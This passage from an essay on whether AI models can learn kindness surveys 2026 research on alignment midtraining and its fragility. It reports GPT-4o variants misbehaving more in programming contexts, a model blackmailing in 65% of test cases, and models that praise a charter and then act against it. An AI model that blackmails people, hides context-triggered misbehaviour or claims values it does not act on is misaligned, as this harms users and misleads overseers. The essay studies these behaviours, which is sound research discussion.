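Misalignment can also stay hidden until a particular context brings it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4o that misbehaved more when a request looked like a programming task. No engineer had designed this conditional response, which is further evidence that such responses needn't take extra work. It also supports the weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim, because this dependence on context is no use to anyone.

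### Changing what models read about AI

If models pick up expectations about AIs from text, developers could change the text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and varied only the training text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AIs, which behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action.

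| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever was in ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little, because of filtering | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories about good AIs helped much more than removing stories about bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios the stories had not covered. It also lasted through fine-tuning. When both models were fine-tuned identically and instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on stories about well-behaved AIs still chose badly only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

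These are short multiple-choice questions for small models, and Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind. The documents also didn't protect models from emergent misalignment.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, which the researchers then trained to reason. The model still did better on Tice's questions after training on documents about good AIs, though the improvement was smaller. In more realistic conversations, documents about good AIs and bad AIs mostly had similar effects, and neither kind made a reliable difference on tasks where the model acted by itself. Perhaps both kinds simply draw a model's attention to AI behaviour.

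Anthropic had better results with different documents. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning.

The two companies' results needn't conflict. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it supported what the documents had taught. OpenAI rewarded success at mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, and deliberately left out safety training. An early disposition may last only if later training supports it, or at least doesn't work against it.

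Two other studies fit this reading, and one is about compassion itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 documents that linked concern for animals with good results and with being a good AI assistant. It scored 77% on a test of compassion towards animals, while a model trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. The comparison is uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the questions and answers. In a separate comparison, models trained on animal welfare documents also showed more compassion for humans than did models trained on documents about urban density, although the animal welfare documents never mentioned humans.

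Brazilek and Tidmarsh then gave both models ordinary fine-tuning that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 both were about 52%. The first model's extra compassion disappeared even though nobody had trained it to be callous.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a model's later training conflicts with its earlier training. The models assigned crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same crew. The correct answers therefore didn't show which motive the model should have, just as seeing a stranger carry a suitcase off a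 train doesn't show an onlooker the stranger's motive.

When the two motives later came apart, models mostly followed whichever they had read about:

| Documents in midtraining | Practice examples | Choices that fit the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | All ambiguous | 90% |
| Charter | 2% clearly favour profit | 13% |
| Profit | All ambiguous | 92% |
| Profit | 2% clearly favour the charter | 46% |

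That 2% was 164 examples, compared with about 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of midtraining. Afterwards, the model that had read about the charter still praised it in conversation about as much as before. In a version with reinforcement learning, a model often reasoned about the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheap crew anyway. Models, like people, can endorse values they don't act on, so a designer can't test how a model treats people by asking whether it cares about them.

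These models also learned little about rules that nobody had shown them in practice. The charter documents raised the larger model's compliance with such rules from 19% to 53%, but it followed the practised rules almost perfectly with or without the documents. Baines and colleagues ran most of their experiments once, and they expect that leading companies have better methods.

### Two bad arguments

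Even if children learn to be kind, it doesn't follow that machines can learn it too, because children learn with a human starting state and human training signals. The chess program could run in the same house as a child for ten years and learn nothing about kindness. On Byrnes's theory, even a human child would learn something quite different from a friend's pain if the child enjoyed it.

Even if kindness is innate in humans, in any sense of "innate", it doesn't follow that machines can't have it. If kindness is unlearned in humans, a machine might still learn it, as the starling might learn the cowbird's song. If it is an adaptation, engineers could copy the mechanism without repeating its evolution, and Wang and colleagues showed that they can even repeat a crude version of that evolution. Yudkowsky accepts that silicon could in principle run any machinery that carbon can, but argues that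 copying a human upbringing doesn't produce that machinery.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make roughly this more careful argument: kindness depends on so many accidents of human history that machines are unlikely to acquire it by chance. The interactionist criticism does not refute this. But the argument depends on how many routes lead to kindness, and the human route is only one of them. AI designers can use human text, which evolution did not have. The experiments above suggest that training on it can quite easily make a model behave considerately, but that the behaviour is fragile. They provide much less evidence about whether such a model has anything like concern.

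### What a designer can still ask

The narrower question is more useful to a designer than either argument. If a model answers a grieving user gently, its developers can ask at what stage the tendency appeared, which input produced it, and what later training would remove it. If the model learns from reward, they can also ask what reward it gets for being kind when nobody is watching.

Developers can answer such questions far more directly than psychologists can. They can copy a model and train each copy differently, which is impossible with a child. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) instead gave models different documents and then identical fine-tuning, and the models adopted different values. This is much like moving rat pups from different litters to the same mother.

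Baines and colleagues went further and varied both stages in three models, plotting how often each model followed the charter for many combinations of documents and practice examples. This gave them the kind of norm of reaction Richard Lewontin wanted. The practice examples made more difference than the documents, but as Lewontin would have warned, that holds only for the amounts they tried.

Such experiments can take a lot of computing. Each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, which is why they trained only one of each kind. Developers can also misread the results. Suppose either stories about kind AIs or rewards for kind answers are enough to make a model kind, just as either praise or the pleasure of ending distress could be enough for the hypothetical girl. Removing one at a time will then make both look unnecessary, and a company that dropped both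 would lose the kindness.
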